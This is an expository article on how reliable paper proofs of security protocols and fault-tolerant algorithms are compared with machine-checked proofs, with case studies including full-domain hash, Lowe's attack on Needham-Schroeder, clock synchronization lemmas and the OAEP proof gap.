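# How much assurance paper proofs of security protocols give before they are machine-checked

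## Paper proofs, machine-checked proofs and where each can be wrong

A security protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages using cryptography, so that an outsider cannot read them, forge them or impersonate one of the parties. Electronic payments, home banking and electronic elections depend on such protocols. Cortier and Kremer (2014) write in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* that these protocols differ from other safety-critical systems because their properties must hold against an adversary. Testing helps little because a tester tries only the attacks that somebody has already thought of. Cryptographers therefore ask for proofs. They have done so routinely since roughly the late 1990s, according to Koblitz and Menezes (2019) in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*.

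Most of these are paper proofs, which consist of prose and mathematics that only human readers check. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program has verified every step. Mechanization means turning a paper proof into a machine-checked one, or analysing the protocol from scratch with a tool. Proofs of both kinds have failed, some because a step did not follow and others because the system they correctly described was not in use.

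### What a security theorem states

A security theorem needs a precise description of the protocol, including how the parties choose their keys and which incoming values they check. It also needs an adversary model, which lists what the attacker may see and do, such as asking honest users for signatures, within some limit on computing time. The security goal is usually an event that must not happen, such as the attacker producing a valid signature that the owner of the key never made. Finally, the theorem needs an assumption, typically that some mathematical problem is hard. It then states that if the assumption holds, any attacker within the model has only a small probability of causing the event. Koblitz and Menezes, long-standing critics of the field's proofs, call this meaning of "proof" "conditional and contingent". They prefer the word "argument" because outsiders take "proof" to mean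 certainty.

The assumption is usually connected to the goal by a reduction, an argument that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem. In *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs*, Barthe, Crespo and colleagues trace the approach to Goldwasser and Micali's article "Probabilistic Encryption". Bellare and Rogaway's signature scheme, full-domain hash, is simple enough to illustrate a complete reduction.

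The scheme is based on RSA. The signer publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can compute f(x) = xᵉ mod N. Given a number y, the signer can easily find the x for which f(x) = y by using a secret exponent, but this is assumed to be hard for everyone else. A hash function H turns a message of any length into a number, and here it spreads messages over the full domain of f, hence the name. The signature on a message M is the x for which f(x) = H(M). The recipient verifies it by computing f(x) and checking that the result equals H(M).

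In the adversary model, a forger sees the public key and can obtain signatures on messages of its choice and ask for hash values. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a message it never asked to have signed. The proof also treats the hash function H as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random number for each new input and the same number when an input is repeated.

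Suppose a forger wins with probability ε. In *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, Bellare and Rogaway (1996) use this forger to build an inverter, a program that receives a random y and must find the x with f(x) = y without the secret exponent. The inverter runs the forger as a subroutine and simulates both the signer and the hash function.

1. It picks a random j between 1 and q, where q is the number of hash values the forger's run will involve.
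2. For every hash request except number j it chooses a random r and returns f(r). For request number j it returns y.
3. When the forger wants a signature on a message with hash f(r), the inverter returns r. This is a valid signature, and the inverter did not need the secret exponent to make it.
4. If the forger ends with a forged signature x on message number j, then f(x) = y, and the inverter has its solution.

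Because f is a permutation (it shuffles the numbers in its domain), f(r) is as random as y, so the forger cannot tell which j the inverter picked. The forgery is therefore on message j with probability 1/q. The inverter cannot sign message j, but when the guess is right it never has to, since a forgery counts only on a message that the forger never had signed. The inverter therefore succeeds with probability ε′ ≥ ε/q, in the forger's running time plus about one RSA computation per request. This means that if nobody can invert RSA with probability above ε′, nobody can forge with probability above q·ε′.

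That factor q matters in practice. Bellare and Rogaway allow the forger 2³⁰ signatures and 2⁶⁰ hash computations. Even if the chance of inverting RSA is 2⁻⁶¹, the theorem then guarantees only that the chance of forgery is at most about one half. Cryptographers call a reduction loose if it loses a large factor like this, and tight if it loses almost nothing. Bellare and Rogaway got a tight reduction by adding randomness to the hashing, which slightly changed the scheme.

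Coron's *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (2000) improves the proof for the same scheme. His inverter puts y into many hash values instead of one, returning y·f(r) with a small probability and f(r) otherwise. It can sign any message whose hash is f(r). If the forger signs a message whose hash is y·f(r), dividing the forgery by r gives the solution, because RSA preserves multiplication. The loss drops to roughly the number of signatures the forger obtains. The key's owner can limit that number, but not the number of hashes a forger computes. Coron later published a proof that no reduction could do better. Kakvi and Kiltz, in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, found a flaw in that proof and showed that the result holds only for a restricted class of functions f.

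Both reductions have also been machine-checked. In *Formally Certifying the Security of Digital Signature Schemes* (2009), Zanella Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues wrote them out in Coq, now Rocq, at about 3,000 lines each, a third of which went on basic facts about probability. They calculate that, for a forger with 2²⁰ signatures and 2⁶⁰ hashes, a 2,048-bit N is large enough under Coron's bound but too small under the original one. Their version of the original bound also differs slightly from the published one. The 1996 theorem defines q as the number of signature requests plus hash requests, and the machine-checked theorem adds 1 for the hash of the forged message. The 1996 proof includes that extra hash in its running time but omits it from its probability, a slip with no practical effect. The researchers did not machine-check the running time, which their tool could not certify automatically,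 and they suggest a quick look at the inverter's code instead.

### Two models of the attacker

The full-domain-hash proof belongs to the computational model, where messages are strings of bits, attackers are efficient algorithms that may use randomness, and security means that they succeed only with small probability. The symbolic model, which goes back to Dolev and Yao, represents messages as formal terms instead of bits. It treats encryption as a black box that obeys an equation such as Dec(Enc(m, k), k) = m, so decrypting with the right key returns the message. The attacker controls the network and can intercept, block, modify or craft messages (Barthe, 2026, *Formalization of Security*), but can derive new terms only by the equations.

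*SoK*, a survey by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, shows what the symbolic model loses by simplifying. A symbolic attacker who lacks any part of a key cannot decrypt at all, whereas a computational attacker who knows some of the key's bits has less work left to do. Any equation that the modeller leaves out weakens the symbolic attacker further. If the model omits the algebra of exclusive-or, for example, the analysis misses attacks that exploit it. In return, the symbolic model lets programs search large protocols for logical flaws automatically, while a computational proof takes experts a long time to write and to read.

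### What the machine does

A model checker automates such searches. It takes a model and a property, for instance that the attacker never learns the session key, and works through the states that the model can reach. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the steps that led there, which are an attack that anybody can replay on paper. A search that finds no attack is harder to interpret. Some tools consider only a fixed number of sessions (separate runs of the protocol), and Barbosa and colleagues point out that some protocols are secure for N sessions and insecure for more. Other tools can rule out attacks for any number of sessions, but the general problem is undecidable, so they may run forever without an answer.

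With a proof assistant, people, and now AI systems, write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in the assistant's language, and a core program called the kernel checks each step against the axioms and rules of a logic. The rest of the proof assistant is a large body of software for finding and composing proofs. Bugs in this software do no harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains for the proof assistant Lean. Specialists call this design the de Bruijn criterion. The kernel of one system, HOL Light, has only several hundred lines of code, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019). By contrast, CryptoVerif, the automatic prover that reproduced the full-domain-hash result in 2006, had 14,800 lines by Koblitz and Menezes's count. Zanella Béguelin and colleagues deny that CryptoVerif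 gives high assurance.

The main argument for trusting a kernel over a long paper proof is that the kernel is short and stays the same from theorem to theorem, whereas each new paper proof needs fresh readers for every line. Specialists can inspect the kernel once, compare it with a second checker written independently, or even prove it correct. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) cites a project called Candle that has proved HOL Light's kernel correct. A false step in a machine-checked proof is then accepted only if the kernel has a fault that lets it through. *QED at Large* (2020) credits the argument to Pollack, who cautioned in 1998 that the checker's source may be compact and readable, but the programming language it is written in may have a complicated semantics.

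A kernel is called "trusted" because everything depends on it, even if it doesn't deserve trust, so *Metamath Zero* (2019) proposes "correctness-critical" as the more accurate term. Until July 2026, Lean's kernel had a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted, and every other statement follows from False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the fix. Two months later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed fixes for three soundness issues that adversarial testing with AI had found.

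### Five kinds of error

Barbosa and colleagues divide the failures of paper proofs into two kinds, erroneous arguments and inappropriate modelling. A finer division is useful when considering machine-checked proofs, because machine checking removes only some of these failures. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument error | A step of the proof does not follow | The proof multiplies the probabilities of two events that are not independent. |
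| Specification error | A definition or theorem does not state what its authors meant | The theorem forbids the attacker to learn the whole key, and so permits all but one bit. |
| Model error | The model omits or misstates a relevant fact about attackers, hardware or the environment | The attacker in the model has no clock; the real one times the server's replies. |
| Implementation gap | The code that runs differs from the thing proved | The protocol on paper rejects a repeated message; the programmer left that check out. |
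| Trusted-base error | Something that a machine-checked proof relies on is faulty | The checker mishandles very large numbers and accepts a proof that 0 = 1. |

Proof assistants catch errors in the argument but not in the specification, because the kernel checks a proof against a statement and cannot check whether the statement means what its writer intended. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration in Lean, warns that the system offers no guarantee against false statements by its users or by AI tools. Barthe and colleagues, who build the cryptographic proof assistant EasyCrypt, say that a reader may skip the details of a machine-checked proof but must still study its statement carefully.

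Model errors survive machine checking too. Barthe and colleagues cite attacks that exploit error messages or execution time, and acknowledge that machine-checked cryptography had until then ignored such leaks. A false hardness assumption is also a model error, because it is a mistake about what attackers can compute. A model can depart from reality without being in error, though. No actual hash function is a random oracle, and Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi devised schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with any concrete hash function. Koblitz and Menezes reply that all such schemes are contrived, and that in more than two decades nobody has produced a convincing failure in practice. Present evidence favors their view, which is why the definition of a model error includes the word "relevant".

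The difference between a model error and an implementation gap can be small. If a server leaks its key through the time it takes to reply, that is a model error when the proof never mentions time, but an implementation gap when the proof requires every reply to take equally long and the code does not comply.

The trusted base of a machine-checked proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For full-domain hash, Zanella Béguelin and colleagues list their formal versions of the scheme, the security statement and probabilistic programs, together with Coq's proof checker, or kernel. Readers don't have to trust the 3,000 lines of argument. But the base can also include software beyond the kernel's logic. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to mark a few nonsensical lines as a correct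 proof of that theorem. Although the kernel's logic was sound, they could do this because of a fault in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text.

### Four outcomes

The kind of error in a security proof does not determine how much damage it does. Koblitz and Menezes distinguish four outcomes after someone finds a fault. In the mildest, a patch or a new proof restores the same result, perhaps after a small change to the protocol. In a worse case, only a weaker result can be proved, with a stronger assumption or a looser reduction. The missing 1 in the full-domain-hash bound weakens the result too little to affect anyone's choice of keys, but losing another factor of 2⁴⁰ would affect it. Sometimes no one finds a satisfactory proof, and there is only a heuristic argument that seems to rule out the same attacks. And sometimes there is a realistic attack, which means that the theorem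 was false. Koblitz and Menezes's list of notable flawed proofs includes one for a cipher construction that had to be withdrawn.

They advise assuming there is an attack until someone has established which outcome applies. They object when colleagues call proofs indispensable but treat the errors in them as minor.

They drew up this scale for faulty arguments, but it also applies to the other kinds of error. The one difference is that with a model error or an implementation gap, the attack may work even if every line of the proof is correct.

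The kind of fault found also depends on who or what is looking. Readers who work through the text find errors in the argument and sometimes notice that a definition is too weak. Attackers can ignore the text and target the running system, where model errors and implementation gaps are exposed. Automated tools detect steps that do not follow and protocol runs that break a stated property, but they miss anything left out of the model.

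## 1978 to 1996: The first hand arguments that machines found wrong

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, two groups of researchers set out to check published correctness arguments by machine. One group studied protocols for proving identity over a network, and the other studied algorithms that keep an aircraft's duplicate computers synchronized. Both found serious errors, though in at least one case people noticed the error before the machine had checked anything.

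### The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) proposed several protocols that let two parties on a network verify each other's identity. One uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a party B's public key but only B can decrypt it. The full version has seven messages, four to fetch public keys from a server and three to authenticate the parties. Here {X}Kb stands for X encrypted with B's public key.

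1. A sends B {Na, A}Kb. Na is a nonce, a random number that A generates for this run only.
2. B sends A {Na, Nb}Ka, which returns A's nonce along with a new one from B.
3. A sends B {Nb}Kb.

The idea is that only B can decrypt the first message, so whoever returns Na should be B. Likewise, only A can decrypt the second, so whoever returns Nb should be A.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, used a logic of belief to analyse the protocol, which Needham had helped design. They rewrote each message as a statement that its sender believed, listed what each party believed at the start, and applied rules to derive what each believed at the end. Under the rule for secrets, if A believes that only A and B know Na, and A receives a statement combined with Na, A may believe that B made the statement. If A also knows that the statement is recent, A may believe that B still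 believes it.

The derivation for this protocol concludes that A and B each know the other's public key and believe that the other accepts a nonce as their shared secret. Burrows and colleagues add that the two can use the nonces to sign later messages. For example, if B receives {X, Na}Kb, B may deduce that A sent X. The analysis also exposed a weakness that Denning and Sacco had pointed out in 1981. Neither party can tell whether the server's message containing the other's public key is recent, so an intruder could replay an old message whose public key matches a leaked private key. Timestamps would prevent this.

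Burrows and colleagues stated at the outset that they allowed for hostile intruders but made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal". A principal is any person or computer that takes part in the protocol.

### Lowe's attack

Six years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) described an attack by such a participant. The intruder, I, is an ordinary user of the network with its own public key, but it can also intercept messages and send messages under a false name. It takes part in two runs at once, one with A under its own name and one with B under A's name.

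1. A starts a normal session with I by sending {Na, A}Ki.
2. I decrypts this, encrypts the contents with B's key and sends {Na, A}Kb to B, posing as A.
3. B replies to A with {Na, Nb}Ka. I intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. I forwards the reply to A unchanged. A is waiting for an answer from I, and this one has the right form and contains Na.
5. A decrypts it, takes Nb for I's nonce and returns it to I as {Nb}Ki.
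6. I decrypts that, learns Nb and sends {Nb}Kb to B, who concludes that A has set up a session.

A has followed the rules and has never tried to contact B. The intruder, I, now knows both nonces and can go on impersonating A. In Lowe's example, B is a bank, and I sends it the two nonces with a request to transfer £1,000 from A's account to I's.

The fix is for B to put its own name in the second message, making it {B, Na, Nb}Ka. At step 4, A then finds B's name where it expects I's, and stops. In 1994 Abadi and Needham, two of the logic's three authors, published the principle that a message should name any party whose identity is essential to its meaning. Lowe presents the fix as an instance of that principle.

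Lowe later described the 1989 analysis as an incorrect proof, but its derivation is valid and the fault is in a premise. The analysis assumes B believes from the start that only A and B know Nb, but in the attack A passes Nb to I in good faith. This can happen only because A is willing to talk to a dishonest user, which the logic did not allow for. The failure is therefore a model error, not an argument error. A proof checker would have accepted the derivation, and Burrows and colleagues had checked some of their derivations by machine.

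One could also blame the translation into the logic. In the rewritten form of the second message, B states that Nb is a secret shared by A and B. The real message contains two numbers and does not name B. Burrows and colleagues thought the rewritten forms were better specifications and recommended that designers work from them. Lowe's fix adds B's name, which the rewritten form already included, to the real message.

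### By hand or by tool

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe analysed the three messages with FDR, a model checker for CSP. CSP is a notation for processes that run in parallel and communicate. He described A and B as processes and added the most general intruder he could define, a symbolic attacker in control of the network. As in the 1995 paper, the intruder is also a legitimate user with whom A may start a session.

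FDR checked two properties. It found no violation of the first, that A completes a session with B only if B has taken part. The second was that B completes a session with A only if A has started one with B. FDR found that the attack above violates this property, producing a sequence of eight events after which B accepts A even though A has only tried to reach I. Such tests typically took less than two minutes.

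It is less clear than later accounts suggest that Lowe first found the attack with FDR. In the 1996 paper he writes that he used FDR "to discover" the attack, but also that he had reported it before, and in the 1995 paper he mentions no tool. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, credits model checking, but dates the discovery to 1996, after the attack was in print. Lowe's wording favours FDR, but the papers do not rule out that he found the attack by hand and then used it to try out the tool. Either way, FDR could find the attack only because Lowe chose to model an intruder who was also a user of the network. Otherwise A would never have sent the first message and the attack could not have started.

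FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol, but it had searched only a system with one initiator and one responder, each able to run the protocol once. To cover networks of any size, Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. The first assurance for the corrected protocol therefore rested partly on a paper proof. One of its assumptions is that an intruder cannot split an encrypted message into smaller encrypted messages. Lowe warned that this can be false under cipher block chaining, a method of encrypting long messages, and that his proof does not apply there. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved the corrected protocol secure with real rather than idealized cryptography, provided the encryption meets standard definitions of security.

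### Keeping an aircraft's clocks together

In aviation, the threat is usually a broken component rather than an attacker. *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (Rushby and von Henke, 1993) cites a common requirement that an airliner's flight-control system have less than a 10⁻⁹ chance per hour of failing catastrophically. No single computer is that reliable, so several do the same calculations and vote on the result. On an experimental F-16, engineers let the computers run unsynchronized. During one test flight, each computer classified the others as failed, although no hardware had failed, and the aircraft returned under the control of one of them.

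Synchronizing the computers is hard because a faulty clock can show different times to different observers. Suppose A's clock reads 2:00 and C's reads 2:01, while B's broken clock shows 1:58 to A and 2:03 to C. To A, B appears further behind than C is ahead, so A sets its clock back. C sets its clock forward for the opposite reason, and the two good clocks move apart. Engineers call this kind of fault Byzantine. An algorithm that tolerates all Byzantine faults would also tolerate an attacker who had taken over the faulty component.

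In 1985 Lamport and Melliar-Smith published the interactive convergence algorithm for synchronizing computers' clocks, with a proof of its correctness. At regular intervals each computer reads the difference between its own clock and every other clock, replaces any difference larger than a limit Δ with zero, averages the results and adjusts its clock by the average.

A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose that m of the n computers are faulty, that good clocks are at most δ apart, and that reading a good clock involves an error of at most ε. Two good computers' estimates of a third good clock then differ by at most 2ε. Their estimates of a faulty clock can differ by up to δ + 2Δ, since it can show each of them a time up to Δ away from that computer's own. After averaging, the two good clocks are apart by at most

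((n − m)·2ε + m(δ + 2Δ)) / n.

This is at most δ if δ ≥ 2ε + 2mΔ/(n − m). The limit Δ must be at least δ + ε, or the computers would throw away good readings. Together, these conditions require n > 3m, so at least four clocks are needed to tolerate one fault.

The sketch assumes that all computers adjust their clocks at the same instant and that the clocks do not drift between adjustments. Without those simplifications, the proof needs five lemmas and an induction over successive resynchronizations. Rushby and von Henke, who worked for NASA at the research institute SRI International, thought the published version unusually precise, but after several days of study they still could not convince themselves of every detail. In 1988 they began to mechanize it in EHDM, SRI's system for writing and checking proofs. They found that four of the five lemmas were false or flawed and that the main induction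 was incorrect. Their NASA report, *Formal Verification of a Fault Tolerant Clock Synchronization Algorithm* (1989), describes each fault.

| Part of the proof | What was wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Main induction | It had to show that good clocks stay less than δ apart, but showed only "approximately less than δ". | Exact inequalities, with small extra terms in the bound on δ |
| Lemma 1 | It relied on a clock being good at a time that might fall outside the period for which the proof assumed this. | A new assumption limiting the size of the clock differences that a computer reads |
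| Lemma 2 | Its time interval was too wide for the assumption about good clocks. | New constraints on the length of each period and the size of corrections |
| Lemma 3 | Its time interval was too wide, in a statement more general than the proof needed. | A simpler statement |
| Lemma 4 | It needed an exact bound, but Lemma 1 supplied an approximate one. | Exact inequalities |

Lamport and Melliar-Smith had used approximations to simplify the calculations. Rushby and von Henke found that removing the approximations made the proof both correct and simpler.

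The main theorem still held, but under changed conditions. Rushby and von Henke credit Lamport and Melliar-Smith with the substance of all the arguments and say that they themselves only took care of details, some of them important. But anyone who builds hardware for the algorithm now has to guarantee the new limit on clock readings. These argument errors were near the mild end of Koblitz and Menezes's scale but not at it, because the repaired theorem rests on a stronger assumption.

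De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in 1979 that confidence in proofs depends on a "social process" of scrutiny. But as far as Rushby and von Henke knew, no reader had reported these flaws, which are easy to see once pointed out. Rushby and von Henke say that mechanization made them read carefully enough to find the flaws. The initial work took a little over one person-month. The finished version contained just under 200 proofs, more than half of them about background such as sums and absolute values. One piece of algebra took a day and 13 intermediate lemmas, because EHDM could not yet handle division well.

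The machine-checked version also contained a mistake. Rushby and von Henke had defined a good clock as one whose drift is strictly less than a given bound. If the bound is zero, as it would be for perfect clocks, no clock satisfies the definition. EHDM had accepted the definition, but Bill Young, who repeated the verification in another prover, pointed out the problem. This specification error was harmless because real clocks drift. Rushby and von Henke corrected the definition and used EHDM to prove that their axioms were consistent.

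### An agreement algorithm that did not work

Synchronized computers must also agree on their inputs before they vote. If one computer reads a sensor and sends the value to the rest, a Byzantine fault may make it send different values to different receivers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease had solved this by having the receivers tell one another what they received and take the majority. To survive m Byzantine faults, their method needs more than 3m computers. With this method, four, five or six computers can survive only one fault, even if the faults are simple crashes in which a computer sends no data.

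Thambidurai and Park tried to tolerate more faults with the same number of computers by distinguishing three kinds of fault. A benign fault produces a value that every good receiver can recognize as bad, a symmetric fault sends the same wrong value to everyone, and an asymmetric fault is Byzantine. In their Algorithm Z, a computer that receives an obviously bad value records it as E, for error, and passes on E. All computers ignore E when they take the majority. Thambidurai and Park published a proof that Z, with *m* rounds of relaying, survives *a* asymmetric, *s* symmetric and *b* benign faults if *m* is at least *a* and there are more than 2*a* + 2*s* + *b* + *m* computers.

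In *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, Lincoln and Rushby (1993) showed that Z can fail with five computers, one benign fault, one Byzantine fault and one relaying round. The formula allows this case, since 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 is less than 5. Suppose the sender has the benign fault and one of the four receivers is Byzantine. The three good receivers record E and relay it to one another, while the Byzantine receiver sends each of them a different ordinary value. Each good receiver then holds three Es and one ordinary value. It discards the Es and adopts the ordinary value, so the good receivers all end up with different values, and adding more of them does not help.

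The error was in the proof's first lemma, which says that all good receivers get the correct value from a good sender. Thambidurai and Park had not considered the case where that value is E, which arises whenever a good receiver relays an error. Like the errors in the clock proof, this was a mistake in the argument, but it was much more serious because it hid the fact that the theorem was false and the algorithm fails in simple circumstances. The mistake apparently did not affect MAFT, the fault-tolerant computer for which engineers at Allied-Signal had introduced mixed fault models. A group at Allied-Signal had developed corrected versions of Z.

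Lincoln and Rushby found the flaw before any machine checking, while studying the paper proof to prepare it for PVS, another SRI proof assistant. Mechanization helped more with the repair. Their first idea was to relay errors under a second mark, RE, for "reported error", but a Byzantine sender can exploit this by sending E to one receiver, RE to another and an ordinary value to a third. Further variants failed in other cases. They had written informal proofs for these faulty repairs too, and had found them "rather convincing". They write that they confronted the cases they had overlooked only under the discipline of machine checking.

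The algorithm they finally verified records how many times an error has been passed on. A receiver relays E as R(E), meaning "I report an error", and the next relay turns this into R(R(E)). Each computer strips off one R after voting. In the five-computer example, each good receiver now votes on three R(E)s and one stray value. R(E) wins, and removing the R leaves E, so all three agree that the sender has failed. The new algorithm achieves the bound that Thambidurai and Park had claimed for Z. With six computers, it can tolerate one Byzantine fault and two crashes together, whereas the original method is guaranteed to tolerate only one fault.

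Meyer and Pradhan, like Thambidurai and Park, misjudged mixed faults. Their agreement algorithm handled the simpler faults wrongly and tolerated fewer faulty processors than they had said. Siu, Chin and Yang corrected it in *A Note on Consensus on Dual Failure Modes* (1996).

### Automated search and proof assistants

Protocol analysts turned to automated search. They already had special-purpose programs, such as the Interrogator and the Naval Research Laboratory's NRL Protocol Analyzer, which Meadows's *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* compares with Lowe's use of FDR. Lowe had shown that a general-purpose model checker could quickly find an attack that was only a handful of messages long but had escaped notice for 17 years. He planned to analyse more protocols the same way, and *Security Publications by Gavin Lowe* lists his *Some New Attacks upon Security Protocols*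 from the same year. His method could check only small systems, so he had needed a separate hand proof to cover larger ones. Later tools addressed this limit directly. Cortier and Kremer, who use the Needham-Schroeder protocol as their running example, describe how ProVerif translates a protocol and its attacker into logical rules and reasons about unlimited sessions.

This kind of search was less useful to the aerospace groups because clock readings vary continuously and the theorems had to hold for any number of computers, so there was no small set of states to search. The groups chose proof assistants, and they wanted an argument that people could follow as well as a machine check. Rushby and von Henke wrote in 1989 that they believed in the clock algorithm because working with the prover had made them understand it, not because the prover had accepted it. They extracted a conventional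 proof from the machine-checked one and considered it their main contribution.

After their own informal proofs misled them, Lincoln and Rushby argued that machine-checked verification should be standard for algorithms in safety-critical systems, and that PVS had made it practical enough to be routine. A year later they published *Formal Verification of an Interactive Consistency Algorithm for the Draper FTP Architecture* (1994), which also dealt with mixed faults. For clock synchronization, people continued to guide the provers by hand until *Automated Formal Verification of the TTEthernet Synchronization Quality* (2011) presented an automated proof for a network used in real-time systems.

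## 1994 to 2019: Published cryptographic proofs and the errors readers found

Cryptographers wrote and checked their reductions by hand during the years when the aerospace groups were adopting proof assistants. Textbooks credited rigorous proof with turning cryptography "from an art to a science", and the leading conferences took the same view. According to Koblitz and Menezes, anyone who proposed a new protocol without a security proof could expect sharp criticism and rejection. Two of the schemes described below, OAEP and OCB2, entered international standards with proofs that turned out to be wrong.

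### The gap in the OAEP proof

Plain RSA encryption always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so an attacker can test guesses. The usual remedy is to mix the message with random data first. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, which does this for any trapdoor permutation, a permutation that, like RSA, only the key's owner can invert.

OAEP uses two hash functions, G and H, which the proof treats as random oracles. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random r and computes

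s = G(r) ⊕ (x ‖ 00…0)
t = H(s) ⊕ r
y = f(s ‖ t)

where ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or and ‖ joins two strings. The receiver inverts f to get s and t, recovers r as H(s) ⊕ t, and computes G(r) ⊕ s. If the result ends in the expected zeros, the rest is the message. Otherwise the receiver rejects the ciphertext.

The security goal was resistance to adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. The attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption y\* of one of them, and must tell which one was encrypted. The attacker may request the decryption of any other ciphertext, both before and after seeing y\*. In the weaker "lunchtime" attack, the attacker can request decryptions only before seeing y\*.

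As with full-domain hash, the reduction is a program that uses the attacker to invert f, but it must also answer decryption requests without the private key. Bellare and Rogaway had the program record the attacker's hash requests. An attacker who builds a valid ciphertext should have asked for both H(s) and G(r), because otherwise the required zeros would appear only by luck. So the program can search the recorded requests for a pair that produces the ciphertext and recover the message from it.

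In *OAEP Reconsidered*, which he first circulated in 2000, Shoup found an exception. Whoever created y\* used the value G(r\*), which the attacker never requested. If the attacker can make a new valid ciphertext that reuses r\*, the program has no record of a request for G(r\*) and wrongly rejects the ciphertext. Giving the program r\* would not help, because it would then already have the information it was supposed to get from the attacker.

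To see how r\* can be reused, suppose the attacker knows s\* and t\*, the two halves inside y\*. It picks some bits Δ to flip in the message and sets

s = s\* ⊕ (Δ ‖ 00…0)
t = t\* ⊕ H(s\*) ⊕ H(s).

Then H(s) ⊕ t equals H(s\*) ⊕ t\*, which is r\*. The new ciphertext therefore decrypts to the original message with the bits in Δ flipped and the zeros intact. The attacker has it decrypted and flips the bits back to recover the message, without querying G.

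An attacker who knows both halves has already inverted f, so this alone does not refute the theorem. To refute it, Shoup needed a function that is hard to invert but reveals enough for the trick to work. He assumed a one-way permutation f₀ for which anyone can compute f₀(t ⊕ δ) from f₀(t) and δ without learning t, and defined f(s ‖ t) = s ‖ f₀(t). This f is hard to invert because t stays hidden, but it reveals s\*, so the attacker can compute δ = H(s\*) ⊕ H(s) and use it to produce the ciphertext it wants. OAEP with this f is insecure, although f meets the theorem's only condition.

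Shoup proved that a function like f₀ exists relative to an oracle, that is, in a hypothetical world where everyone can query a certain extra function, but he could not show that one exists in the ordinary sense. A standard reduction uses f and the attacker only as black boxes, so it would also have to work in the world with the oracle. Therefore, no standard reduction can prove OAEP secure for every trapdoor permutation.

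The fault was an argument error. Bellare and Rogaway had correctly proved a property they called plaintext awareness, but then asserted without proof that it implied security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. It implies security only against the lunchtime version of these attacks. Shoup adds that they had not made clear which version they meant.

By then RSA-OAEP was the industry standard for RSA encryption, and its security could still be proved because of RSA's algebra. Shoup sketched a proof for exponent 3. Once the program knows s from the attacker's requests, it can find t by using an algorithm by Coppersmith to solve a cubic equation modulo N for a small unknown. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues extended the result to every exponent in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. An attacker who reuses r\* without asking for G(r\*) must at least have asked for H(s\*), so its requests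 include s\*. The paper therefore proved OAEP secure under the stronger assumption that nobody can recover even s from f(s ‖ t). Shoup's f clearly violates that assumption, but for RSA, recovering s is as hard as recovering the whole input, so the usual RSA assumption is enough.

The repaired theorem gives a weaker quantitative guarantee. Shoup points out that an attacker with advantage ε now yields a program that inverts RSA with probability of only about ε², so an advantage of 2⁻³⁰ becomes 2⁻⁶⁰. Boldyreva observes in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the guaranteed security is therefore not very high at practical key sizes. Shoup judged RSA-OAEP secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design", and nobody in this exchange had an attack on it.

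Shoup also offered a variant, OAEP+, which replaces the zeros with a hash of r and x, and gave a full proof of its security. The proof is a sequence of games. The first is the real attack, each later one changes a few rules, and in the last the attacker can only guess. If two successive games run identically unless some event F happens, the attacker's chances of winning them differ by at most the probability of F, so a reader can check one small change at a time. Even so, Shoup said in an earlier draft of his paper that another variant was provably secure, and Coron pointed out that it was not.

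### Proofs that left out part of the attack

*Errors in Computational Complexity Proofs for Protocols* (Choo, Boyd and Hitchcock, 2005) described attacks on three key-agreement protocols and an authentication module, all published with claimed proofs. Boyd had helped design one of the protocols.

That protocol, by Boyd and González Nieto, lets a group agree on a session key. The three-user version follows, where {N1}K2 means the nonce N1 encrypted with U2's public key.

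1. U1 broadcasts the list {U1, U2, U3} and its signature on that list together with {N1}K2 and {N1}K3.
2. U1 broadcasts {N1}K2 and {N1}K3.
3. U2 and U3 each broadcast their name and a nonce, N2 or N3, without encryption.

Everyone then computes the key as a hash of N1, N2 and N3. An eavesdropper sees N2 and N3 but not N1.

The attacker in the security definition controls the network, can corrupt users and take over their long-term keys, and can request the session keys of completed sessions. It wins if it can tell a session's key from a random string without having corrupted that session's participants or requested the key from that session or its partners. Choo and colleagues' intruder, I, is either another registered user or has corrupted one.

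1. U1 starts a session with U2 and U3. I intercepts the broadcasts.
2. I copies {N1}K2 and {N1}K3, signs them with its own key under the list {I, U2, U3}, and broadcasts the result as the start of its own session.
3. U2 and U3 reply to I with N2 and N3.
4. I forwards their replies to U1.

All three honest users now compute the same key. U1 correctly thinks that it shares the key with U2 and U3, but U2 and U3 think they share it with each other and the intruder, I. The intruder cannot compute the key because it does not know N1, but it can still profit. If U1 sends electronic cash under this key, U2 credits the cash to I. Under the definition, U2's session is not a partner of U1's, because U1 and U2 disagree about who is taking part. The attacker may therefore ask for U2's key, which is also U1's.

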